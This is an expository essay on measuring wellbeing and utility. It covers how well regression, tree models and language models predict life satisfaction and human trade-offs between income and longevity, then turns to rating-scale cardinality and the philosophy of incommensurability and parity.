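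The economists whom Robbins criticised wanted a curve like this, having assumed that an extra pound matters less to the rich. The tree-based models produced one from people's own ratings, without anyone choosing its shape beforehand. But using the curve to justify moving money from rich to poor requires assuming that giving people money changes their satisfaction as much as the curve implies, which a comparison between richer and poorer people cannot establish. It also requires assuming that a point on the scale means the same to both groups.

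### Predictions from language models

Language models learn from vast amounts of writing about people's lives, so they might be able to predict wellbeing without any survey data. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), using data on 64,000 people in 64 countries from the World Values Survey, which measures life satisfaction from 1 to 10. They gave four language models a description of each person, including income, education, health and country, and asked the models to predict that person's life satisfaction.

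Regression's predictions were off from people's real answers by 1.37 points on average, while the language models' were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points. Regression had an advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the same survey. The language models were also weak by current standards. They were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, and Gemma 3 27B, a small model from 2025.

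All the methods made their largest errors on people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and the language models did especially badly on them. Compared with the survey data, the language models gave too much weight to unemployment and poor health, and too little to income and how free people feel to run their own lives. Three of the four predicted that education greatly increases satisfaction, although it makes little difference among people with similar incomes, jobs and marriages.

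Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the language models relied on similarities in wording. To test this, they invented pairs of experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and showed the models fake research linking one to high satisfaction and the other to low satisfaction. They then asked about five descriptions whose wording fell between the two. Three of the models' predictions shifted gradually between high and low satisfaction, while Claude's hardly moved. The test shows that wording can influence the predictions. It is weaker evidence that wording caused the mistake about education, because a person who knew nothing else about unicorns and dinosaurs might also guess from similarity.

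Newer models do better in some respects. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in September 2026 on 93,901 people in 66 countries. Respondents' satisfaction was 0.22 points higher for each step up a ten-step income ladder, and the models predicted an increase of 0.24 to 0.28 points. The older models had underestimated the link between income and satisfaction, though the two studies measured it differently.

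The newer models' ratings still varied too little between people. Within an income group, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 points for real ratings, compared with 1.64 for Gemini and between 0.86 and 1.02 for five of the models. As a result, the models often mispredicted how many people in a group would rate their lives 3 or lower.

Most of this narrowing would occur even with a good model. When a model has only some of the information that determines people's ratings, its best predictions usually lie closer to the average than the real ratings do. For a well-calibrated model, the standard deviation of the predictions equals √R² times the standard deviation of the real ratings, so an R² of 0.30 gives 55% of the real spread. Powdthavee found that regression narrowed the spread too. Gemini's wider spread doesn't prove that it captured more of what determines people's ratings, because random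 variation in its answers would also widen the spread.

The models were better at identifying which groups' ratings vary most. Ratings differ more among poor people than among people with middle incomes, and all six models reproduced this pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 still reproduced it when Powdthavee removed income from the descriptions, so it must have used other facts correlated with income, such as education, occupation and going without necessities. These results are about groups, so they don't show whether newer language models now predict individuals' ratings better than regression does.

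### How 94% accuracy can mislead

Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) report 93.8% accuracy in predicting whether people are content or discontented. They used a Danish government survey of about 19,000 people aged 16 to 64, and cut its 243 questions down to 27. Their accuracy isn't directly comparable to an R² of 0.30, because their models sorted people into two classes instead of predicting a rating.

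Nearly everyone in the survey Khan and colleagues used was content. One model they tried without rebalancing the data scored 94.1% for accuracy and 48.5% on another measure, macro F1. If 94.1% of people were content, a rule that labelled everyone content would get exactly those two scores, and so would beat the paper's headline accuracy without identifying any unhappy people.

The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the people it puts in the class who belong there. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two classes, so the small discontented class counts as much as the large content one. The best macro F1 among the standard models was 73.0%. Khan and colleagues report this figure alongside the 93.8%, but it comes from a different model, which had 93.6% accuracy.

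Working back from its other scores, here is roughly what that model would do with 1,000 Danes:

| | Model says content | Model says discontented |
|---|---|---|
| Really content | 905 | 36 |
| Really discontented | 28 | 31 |

The model identifies about half of the discontented people, and more than half of those it flags are content. This is much better than chance, since only 6% of people are discontented. A health service could use the model to decide whom to call first, but could not safely assume that the people it didn't flag were fine. The model's 27 questions also include whether the person is depressed and how content they are with their job. Such information makes prediction easier, and Oparina and colleagues excluded it.

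### Predictors built on behaviour

Surveys are expensive, but phones, websites and government offices already record people's behaviour. Jevons hoped to infer people's feelings from ledgers and price lists, and these records are much more detailed evidence of the same kind.

Early predictions of wellbeing from social media were disappointing. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted the traits of 58,000 volunteers from the pages they had liked on Facebook. They could predict sex and politics quite reliably, but their predictions of life satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.17 with the volunteers' answers, or an R² of about 0.03.

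Phones seemed more promising, at least for mood, which is closer to pleasure than to life satisfaction. Also in 2013, Robert LiKamWa and colleagues reported that MoodScope, a program that tracked calls, messages, app use and location, could predict a user's daily mood with 93% accuracy after two months of training on that user's data. Three years later, Joost Asselbergs and colleagues tried a similar method on 27 students and could not reproduce the result. Simple guesses that ignored the phone data did better than their models. People's moods often change little from one day to the next, so a high accuracy figure can hide the same problem as in the Danish survey.

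Asking about phone habits does not help much either. Saidane, Guelmami and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, surveyed 1,479 Tunisian adults about compulsive internet use, fear of being without a phone, exercise and psychological distress. The best R² was 0.154 for happiness and 0.129 for life satisfaction. A random forest beat regression by 0.001 on happiness, and regression was among the best methods for life satisfaction. Distress alone had a correlation of −0.40 with happiness, equivalent to an R² of 0.16, so the questions about phones and the internet can't have added much.

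Government registers hold facts such as age, marriages, income, employment and home ownership. Most of these are on Oparina and colleagues' short list, which predicted wellbeing with an R² of 0.10 to 0.14. Registers that also cover diagnoses and decades of work history might allow better predictions, but they would still lack the facts about personality and relationships that made the long list much more informative.

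Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examines about 2,000 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, and finds that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that active minutes, active days and the number of conversations on the Claude website had almost no relationship with wellbeing. People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit reported higher wellbeing, but the correlation was only 0.17 for life satisfaction. It was 0.21 for how capable people felt, 0.29 for relationships and 0.36 for self-knowledge.

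The largest of these correlations corresponds to an R² of only 0.13. It is also between two sets of survey answers, so some of it could come from participants' habit of giving high ratings. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, and only 28% of the participants answered again six months later. Among those who did, life satisfaction barely changed, but people aged 18 to 24 rated themselves 0.27 points less capable on a five-point scale.

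The study was observational, so it cannot show whether deliberate use makes people more satisfied or the reverse. The near-zero correlation with time spent also does not show that chatbots are harmless. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and the longer break made people slightly less lonely.

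### From one person to many

A model that predicts individuals' wellbeing poorly can still predict a group's average well. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.67 points, as in the earlier example. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the average for 1,000 people will typically be off by only 1.67/√1,000, or about 0.05 points. A town choosing between two policies mostly needs averages, so an R² of 0.30 could be enough if the errors meet these conditions.

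But averaging more predictions doesn't remove errors that point in the same direction. After adjusting for residents' incomes, health, education and jobs, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' real satisfaction ratings ranged from 2.1 points below the US to 1.0 point above it. The language models' predictions, adjusted in the same way, mostly stayed within half a point of the US. The models predicted average or below-average satisfaction for Mexico, Colombia and Peru, where residents report unusually high satisfaction. They also predicted that Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe would be only slightly below average, although these countries had the lowest adjusted ratings.

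Some systematic errors cancel when the town compares two policies. If a model rates every resident one point too high, for example, it does so under both the bus and the drain. But errors about the effects of what a policy changes, such as income or health, can distort the comparison. Income makes more difference to satisfaction in poorer countries, but the four older language models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere. They also overestimated how much poor health lowers satisfaction. A government in a poor country that used them to choose between cash grants and clinics would tend to undervalue the grants, however many households it included.

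A well-calibrated model gets average wellbeing right but makes people look more similar than they are. It is good enough for a government that wants to raise the average, but a government that wants to help the least satisfied first would, if it relied on the model, underestimate how many of them there are and how badly off they are.

### What a point on the scale is worth

All these tests compare predictions with people's ratings, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can reproduce those ratings. Calculating utility also requires equal gaps between ratings to mean equal differences in wellbeing, because squared errors and averages treat the difference between 2 and 3 as equal to the difference between 8 and 9. If people rank their good and bad years correctly but the gaps between their ratings are uneven in this sense, the ratings are only ordinal, and a model trained on them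 will treat them as cardinal.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose two people in one village both answer 6, while two people in another answer 3 and 10. The second village has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But if the gaps in real satisfaction are larger near the bottom of the scale, answers of 3, 6 and 10 might correspond to satisfaction levels of 1, 6 and 8. The second village's average then falls to 4.5, while the first village's stays at 6. The ranking of the villages reverses even though higher answers still correspond to higher satisfaction.

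Bond and Lang show that, under the usual assumption that satisfaction follows a bell curve, there is always a way to stretch the scale that reverses which of two groups has the higher average, unless both groups have exactly the same spread. They applied this to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each, using stretches they considered plausible.

In Powdthavee's survey data, satisfaction ratings vary about 45% more than average in the lowest income group and about 15% less in the seventh. The seventh group's mean rating is about 1.3 points higher than the lowest group's. Assuming ratings follow a bell curve, the lowest group would have the higher average satisfaction if each step on the scale were about 1.5 times as large as the one below it. Going from 9 to 10 would then be worth about 25 times as much as going from 1 to 2. These figures are rough,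 because answers that stop at 10 can't follow a bell curve exactly, but they suggest that a scale can need to be very uneven to reverse a large difference.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue, in reply to Bond and Lang, that many reversals would require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they don't. Their argument is strongest for large differences between groups. Much less unevenness is needed to reverse a small difference, and many policies have small effects.

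Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) defend the ratings differently in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, by testing whether they predict what people do next. Their data followed people in three countries over four decades, with about 700,000 observations. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it, and people with lower ratings were also more likely to end up in hospital. The relationship was nearly linear, so a one-point difference in rating went with a similar change in the chance of leaving at most points on the scale. A single rating also predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts combined.

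This is good evidence that the ratings give more than a ranking. If the gaps between them were very uneven, it would be surprising for several kinds of behaviour to track them so closely. But it shows only that each step on the scale changes the chance of leaving by about the same amount, and that chance may not rise in proportion to unhappiness. Someone who is twice as miserable at work may not be twice as likely to quit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have a similar limitation.

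Researchers can use response times to test the scale without relying on what people do later. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) assume that people answer slowly when they are close to the border between two answers, such as "happy" and "very happy", and quickly when they are far from it. Response times therefore show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer, which the answers alone do not show. Liu and Netzer rejected the usual bell-curve assumptions in some cases, but their evidence was mostly consistent with the conclusions of the standard methods.

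Another response is to compare the middle person in each group instead of the average, as Le-Yu Chen, Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues recommend for ranking groups. Stretching the scale never changes who is in the middle, so the group with the more satisfied middle person stays ahead. This method doesn't work for Bentham's calculation, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, because the total can't be worked out from the middle person's level.

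Ana and Ben may also use the scale differently, so that his 6 describes a life as satisfying as her 8. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups turn their feelings into answers by the same rule, and consistently rejected the idea. Repeating the question does not help, because if Ben habitually marks low, he will do so again. His habit makes his answers more repeatable, so it counts towards the 0.59 that a model could in principle predict. A model that uses facts about personality may therefore be learning who gives high marks as well as who is satisfied.

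Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which are meant to have the same answer for everybody. If Ana and Ben look at the same grey circle and Ben rates it as less dark, he may tend to avoid high numbers. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, people used the scale in considerably different ways, and these differences correlated with characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for them changed some standard findings about wellbeing but not others. The correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way when they rate circles and when they rate their lives. This is reasonable if they avoid high numbers in general, but less so if, say, they are reluctant to boast.

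These habits also affect what counts as a prediction error. Pataranutaporn and colleagues count it as an error when language models predict smaller differences between countries than the ratings show, which is correct if the aim is to predict ratings. But if Mexicans give higher ratings than other people for equally satisfying lives, the models' lower predictions may be closer to the truth about their lives than the ratings are, whereas if Mexicans really are more satisfied, the predictions are too low. Collecting more ratings from Mexico would not show which explanation is right.

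## Can a language model recover the trade-offs people make?

People can mean different things by an 8 on a rating scale. Choices avoid this problem because nobody has to put a number on how they feel. Utility here means what people prefer. If Ana turns down a better-paid job because it would damage her health, her decision is evidence of how much income she would give up for health. With enough decisions like hers, a legislator could work out exchange rates between goods, such as how much extra income people value as much as an extra year of life. Governments already need such rates to decide whether the benefits of a lower speed limit or a stricter pollution standard outweigh the drawbacks.

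### What wages and surveys fail to reveal

Economists usually value longer life using the extra pay people accept for very small risks of death (Luttmer, 2024, *Living Large or Long?*). Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying that year. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies, so the method values a life at $10 million.

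*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust estimates of how much people value safety that are based on the extra pay for dangerous jobs. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, so the extra pay may compensate for something else, such as night shifts. The people who take these jobs may mind danger less than most. Few people are good at judging small changes in risk, and many act against their own preferences, for example by not wearing a seatbelt. Surveys avoid some of these problems, but people may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the higher-paid job.

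The researchers looked for the same information in a language model, since novels, obituaries and online posts about career regrets contain many hints about the lives people envy or pity. Abdel Haq and colleagues propose a "revelation conjecture", which holds that when a model is told to answer as a member of some population, its choices carry statistical information about that population's preferences. A weak version requires only that the model favor the same option as the majority. In the strongest version, exchange rates calculated from the model's choices equal those calculated from people's choices.

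The conjecture could be true even if the model neither understands anyone's preferences nor has any of its own. It applies to one population, one set of choices and one method of estimation at a time, so success with American adults would not show that it holds for Kenyans.

A sceptic would expect the model to pick whichever story sounds happier. A model that did this could choose winning the lottery over being assaulted, but it couldn't work out how many dollars people would give up for an extra year of life.

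### Choosing between two lives

In 2022, before language models were in wide use, a research assistant wrote 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs, each describing a person's work, family, hobbies, income and death. In one, a folk musician tours the South with her brothers, spends her earnings on cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

Abdel Haq and colleagues then varied the details at random. Income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation, age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and birth year also varied. They added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories. Because they assigned age at death at random, a preference for the longer lives can't be explained by those lives having happier marriages.

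In spring 2025, Americans on an online survey platform each read six pairs of these stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair. Many took a second survey about four weeks later, which repeated one of their earlier pairs. The experiment used 21,270 different scenarios. After weighting the sample to resemble the adult population, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

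They gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and told it that it was an adult American. In one version it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first.

GPT-5.4 could not have copied the human results, because they were not yet public. It might have read about the project, since Luttmer had described the method in a seminar abstract and the team had publicly registered the survey as *Living Large or Long* (2025). But neither the abstract nor the registration gave the measured exchange rate.

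This precaution matters because models can do much better on questions they have seen before. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a test in which simulated respondents came within about 4 percentage points of the real result on a frequently polled question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

### Noise, disagreement and accuracy

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time and different ones 39% of the time. The correlation between their choices is the difference, 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

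This doesn't mean that the model captures people's preferences better than other people understand them. Another stranger sometimes answers carelessly and has tastes of their own, and a model that always gave the typical answer would avoid both problems. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate these effects in three steps.

When people saw the same pair again, they made the same choice 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. We would expect this if 70% of answers expressed a real preference and 30% were random. Both of a person's answers would then express a real preference 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and those would always match. In the other 51% of cases, the answers would match half the time, which brings the total to about 74%. By the same reasoning, only 9% of GPT-5.4's direct answers and 6% of its reasoned answers were random.

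People agree with themselves more often than strangers agree with each other. Noise alone can't explain this gap, so people's preferences must really differ. The researchers assume that the size of the majority varies from pair to pair according to a bell-shaped or U-shaped curve, which they fit to the data. They estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other.

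A program that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a randomly chosen person only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the time, because of the dissenting fifth and the coin tosses. GPT-5.4's 66% and 68% are close to this ceiling. After also allowing for the model's own noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it correctly infers the majority's preference for 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons. They assume in their formula that the model guesses on the remaining pairs and gets half of them right by luck.

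These estimates are imprecise. The 86% has a standard error of 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 100%. The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to choose at random on every pair, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model they are less consistent when two lives are almost equally attractive. A different assumption would change how much of the disagreement counts as noise.

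### The price of a longer life

A model could usually pick the majority's favourite and still have the wrong exchange rate between income and years of life. To find the exchange rates, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly each detail of a story affected the choice. Here are the results, scaled so that people's responses equal 1:

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
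| Income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |

A larger response to something doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives it more weight. As with a reward model's scores, a less noisy chooser responds more strongly to everything. Dividing one response by another solves this problem. If Ana tossed a coin for a fifth of her answers, her responses to income and longevity would both shrink by a fifth, and their ratio would stay the same.

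The value of a longer life relative to income, compared with the human value of 1, is therefore:

- Direct: 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45
- Reasoning: 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27

GPT-5.4's choices imply a value for longevity about 45% above the human value when it answers directly, and about 127% above it when it reasons. If Americans would typically give up 10% of their income for a certain number of extra years of life, the model's direct choices imply giving up about 14% for the same years, and its reasoned choices about 21%. For hardship at work, the model's implied value is about 32% below the human value when it answers directly and 75% above it when it reasons.

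Abdel Haq and colleagues can't rule out that the direct model's values equal the human ones. But they also can't rule out a large difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the model's longevity value stretches from 2% below the human value to 91% above it. For the reasoning model, they can reject equality on longevity.

Their comparison of whole stories is stronger evidence. They calculated how much each of the 28 stories was worth in income, leaving aside the details that they varied at random. A story with a value of 0.5, for example, is worth as much as the average story with about 65% more income. The direct model's values explained 84% of the variation in people's values and were, on average, the same size. The reasoning model's values explained 58% and were typically about 28% too large. As the measurement thesis predicts, the direct model came close to the rate for converting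 marriages, careers and friendships into income that people's choices implied, even though nobody had given it one.

Reasoning improves the model's predictions but worsens its prices. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, which helps to identify the more popular life. Income and longevity appear in every story and differ only in degree, so weighing them may depend more on intuition. Sample summaries of the model's reasoning fit this account. They list a marriage, a failed adoption, an income and an age at death, then name a winner with no assessment of how much each one matters.

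A model can also predict people's choices correctly while getting their trade-offs wrong, because it only has to identify which life they prefer, not by how much. Suppose that, by most people's values, life A gains 3 points over life B for its happier marriage and 1 for its extra years, but loses 2 for its lower income, so A is ahead by 2. A model that doubles the value of the extra years would put A ahead by 3 and still predict the same choice. The error would change the prediction only if the two lives were nearly tied.

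Reasoning may also have helped by reducing the effect of the order of the stories. Order affected the direct model about five times as much as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect was 1.7 times the human one and in the same direction. A smaller order effect makes individual choices easier to predict, but it doesn't correct the weight on income. That weight accounts for most of the gap between the two versions' prices for longevity, because reasoning lowered the model's response to income by 30% and raised its response to longevity by only 10%.

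Six other OpenAI models produced very different values for longevity. GPT-4o's was within about 5% of the human value, although its choices had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's. The reasoning model o3 matched people's choices as well as GPT-5.4's best version did, but its longevity value was 42% too high. GPT-4o mini's was 72% too low. The highest of all these values is about eight times the lowest, and a researcher couldn't have found the one closest to people's by picking the model that best predicted their choices.

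Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend language models as a complement to surveys, for example to test a questionnaire cheaply before paying people to answer it. That use is well supported. They also suggest using the models to study populations that left writing but can't be surveyed, such as people in the past. This is riskier, because without human answers researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-4o mini's price or GPT-5.4's was closer.

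### Hotel rooms and clean rivers

Other researchers have compared models' prices with human ones and found larger errors. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked three models to choose hotel rooms for a traveller. From 240 choices per model, they worked out how much each model would pay for each feature, and compared the results with an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Here are some of the values, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

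| | Guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Hotel club access | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

Guests valued the view more than the club, but all three models ranked the club above the view.

The prices also changed easily with the prompt. When Reusens and colleagues removed the words explaining that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for access fell by more than half. That may be reasonable, since a traveller who wasn't told about the breakfast might also pay less. When the prompt included three past occasions on which the user chose the more expensive room, the models' values for club access rose to between 6 and 10 times their original level, which is harder to defend. When the user was a student on a budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest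 room, however small the saving.

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used a published survey about paying for cleaner rivers and lakes. They asked six models to advise a household on how to vote on a clean-up that would cost it a given amount in tax each year. Economists have long judged answers to such questions without knowing the true value. They check, for example, that support falls as the tax rises and that people will pay at least as much for a large improvement as for part of it.

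Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the simplest check because it recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even for a household earning $75,000 and facing a tax of $3,000 a year. Yet when Alexander and Kling had asked it to name the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check of this kind that the researchers could score. But at an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people surveyed, and GPT-5.6 Terra's averaged about six times.

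Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass tests of coherence by following a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. Coherent answers may therefore still be inaccurate. A legislator who replaced the survey with either model would approve much more expensive clean-ups. The gap between the models' figures and the human ones doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because the human figures are also uncertain and an adviser might reasonably give a different answer from the householder.

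The hotel and water studies both came out years before these tests, so the models may have been trained on the human results, but they still gave different prices. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in a survey experiment on how people judge accuracy. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but often not their size.

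Some errors have shrunk as models improved. Tigre and Souto describe a study in which GPT-3.5 overestimated what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop by a factor of about three, while GPT-4o's estimates were similar to people's.

### The typical person and everyone else

GPT-5.4 had to answer the life-story questions as an unspecified American, so at best it could recover the typical American's preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried giving it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight attitude questions, such as how important it was to them to live a long life. With all this information, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for the direct model and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for the reasoning model. The details changed many of the model's choices but on the whole did not bring them closer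 to the respondent's.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed four collections of surveys and experiments. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both people's answers and the models' predictions, leaving only how each person differs from the average. The squared correlation between the two sets of differences ranged from 2% to 11%. In all four collections, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

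Most of what the models missed was consistent in people's answers rather than noise. In one of the collections, people answered the same questions twice, and about 61% of the variation in their differences from the average was stable. Nearly all of that stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, Ben may value a long life more than most people and mind hard work less, and a general description of him might reveal neither. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

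Longer descriptions helped a little. In another of the collections, the squared correlation rose from 2.2% with basic demographics to 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. An ordinary regression reached 9.0% using the same records, so the records contain information that the language models didn't use. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question being predicted.

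These results also weaken some impressive claims about "digital twins", models given a person's past answers so that they can stand in for that person. Ahn and colleagues re-examined one set of twins and found that they were 89.0% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while predicting the average answer for everyone scored 92.6%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that a low average error in predicting personality questionnaires isn't enough to show that a model has captured an individual, although GPT-4 did capture individuals to a limited extent for some traits.

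Poor predictions of individuals also limit how much digital twins can help researchers estimate averages. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins could reduce the number of people a survey has to question. They found that twins often reproduced average effects but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data needed. In the method they tested, researchers question a small sample, use it to correct the twins' average error, and then use predictions for everyone else to make the estimate more precise. The predictions help only if they show who is above or below the average. At best, the share of interviews saved is the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. Tigre and Souto cite a correlation of 0.20 for twins based on at least 500 answers per person, which would save at most 4% of interviews.

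Averages for the whole population can also hide large errors about groups. In an early study that Tigre and Souto describe, the correlation between GPT-3's simulated answers and real ones was at least 0.90 overall, but about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. A village that relied on such a model might learn what the typical resident wants but be completely wrong about Ben's neighbourhood. Even a correct account of the majority doesn't settle how much weight to give the fifth of people who prefer the other life.

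### Shared preferences or shared mistakes?

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested the model against hypothetical choices, which may be a poor guide to what people want. Respondents typically spent 2.2 minutes on each pair, and nobody had to live the life they picked. Someone who chooses a touring musician's life over a longer and richer one might regret it after a winter of touring.

The model and the respondents could also agree because the same features of a story mislead both. Respondents may give a vivid paragraph about a painful death too much weight against decades of contentment. A model trained on human writing could learn the same mistake and score well for reproducing it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies here too, since choices alone don't show which part of a pattern is preference and which is error.

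Abdel Haq and colleagues propose studying decisions for which researchers already know the best answer and the mistakes people tend to make. If the model gave the best answer where most people go wrong, its other departures from human choices might deserve some trust. If it repeated the mistakes, its close agreement with respondents about life stories would be weaker evidence that either had valued a year of life correctly.

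## Does one scale show that different goods can be compared?

GPT-5.4's choices between life stories implied a price in income for an extra year of life. Any chooser who sometimes takes the longer life and sometimes the richer one will produce such a price once a researcher fits a formula to the choices. Reward models produce numbers even more readily, since they score any text they are given. Even an untrained network would give a sonnet and a tax return different scores. So the existence of a number is no evidence that the goods behind it share a scale. The number is some evidence if it passes a test it could have failed, such as predicting comparisons that were missing from the training data.

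### No common unit, or no ranking

Goods are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, while options are incomparable if they cannot be ranked, even as equals. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that writers have used "incommensurable" for several loosely connected ideas. *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, for example, uses it to mean "incomparable".

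*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) shows why options that share no common unit can still be comparable. There may be no unit that measures both the enjoyment of watching television and the enjoyment of falling in love, yet most people would find it easy to choose between them. A ranking is enough for that choice, but not for the sums that Bentham's legislator has to do. If two options are incomparable, no number can settle the choice between them, even for one person.

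Some goods might have a complete ranking but no exchange rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one good is worth more than any amount of another. Suppose Ana would never accept any added risk to her daughter's life for a holiday. If a reward model scores the daughter's survival 20 points above her death and a holiday at 1 point, then maximising the expected score means taking the holiday at a 4% risk, since the expected loss is only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points. A larger gap would lower the acceptable risk, but never to zero. True trumping may be rare, though, since parents who drive their children to the beach accept a small risk for a day out.

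### The small-improvement argument

Many philosophers assume that if two options are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Her first argument asks what happens when one option gets slightly better. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. If Ana faces that choice, the argument runs as follows:

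1. Neither career is better for Ana than the other.
2. The law career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original law career.
3. The better-paid law career is still not better than the music career.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, they are not equally good.
5. So neither career is better, and they are not equal.

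The careers might still be incomparable. To rule that out, Chang gives a second argument, which begins by comparing Mozart with a terrible painter. Mozart is clearly the better artist, so the two are comparable. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par.

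In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, but removing enough grains does. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap", in which case a long series of harmless steps could end at an incomparable pair. Elson's objection does not affect the small-improvement argument, so the two careers could still be incomparable. Incomparability would be as much a problem for a reward model as parity, because a single score can represent neither.

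### Ignorance and vagueness

The simplest reply to the small-improvement argument is that one career is better and Ana doesn't know which. Suppose she thinks law could be anywhere from 20 points worse for her than music to 20 points better, with every value equally likely. A raise in law worth 2 points increases the chance that law is better only from 50% to 55%, so she would reasonably still hesitate even though one career is better.

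In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, in which she first rules out ignorance as an explanation. Goodman retells her example of a diner who cares only about whether apple pie or lemon sorbet is tastier. She may find neither tastier and prefer the pie with cream to the pie without, yet still not find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet. She has tasted both and is the authority on what tastes good to her, so she seems to have nothing left to learn.

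The example works only if people can't be wrong about small differences in their own pleasure. That is doubtful, given how often people change their answers when researchers repeat a comparison. The example also differs from most important decisions, such as choosing a career, because people can't sample the options first.

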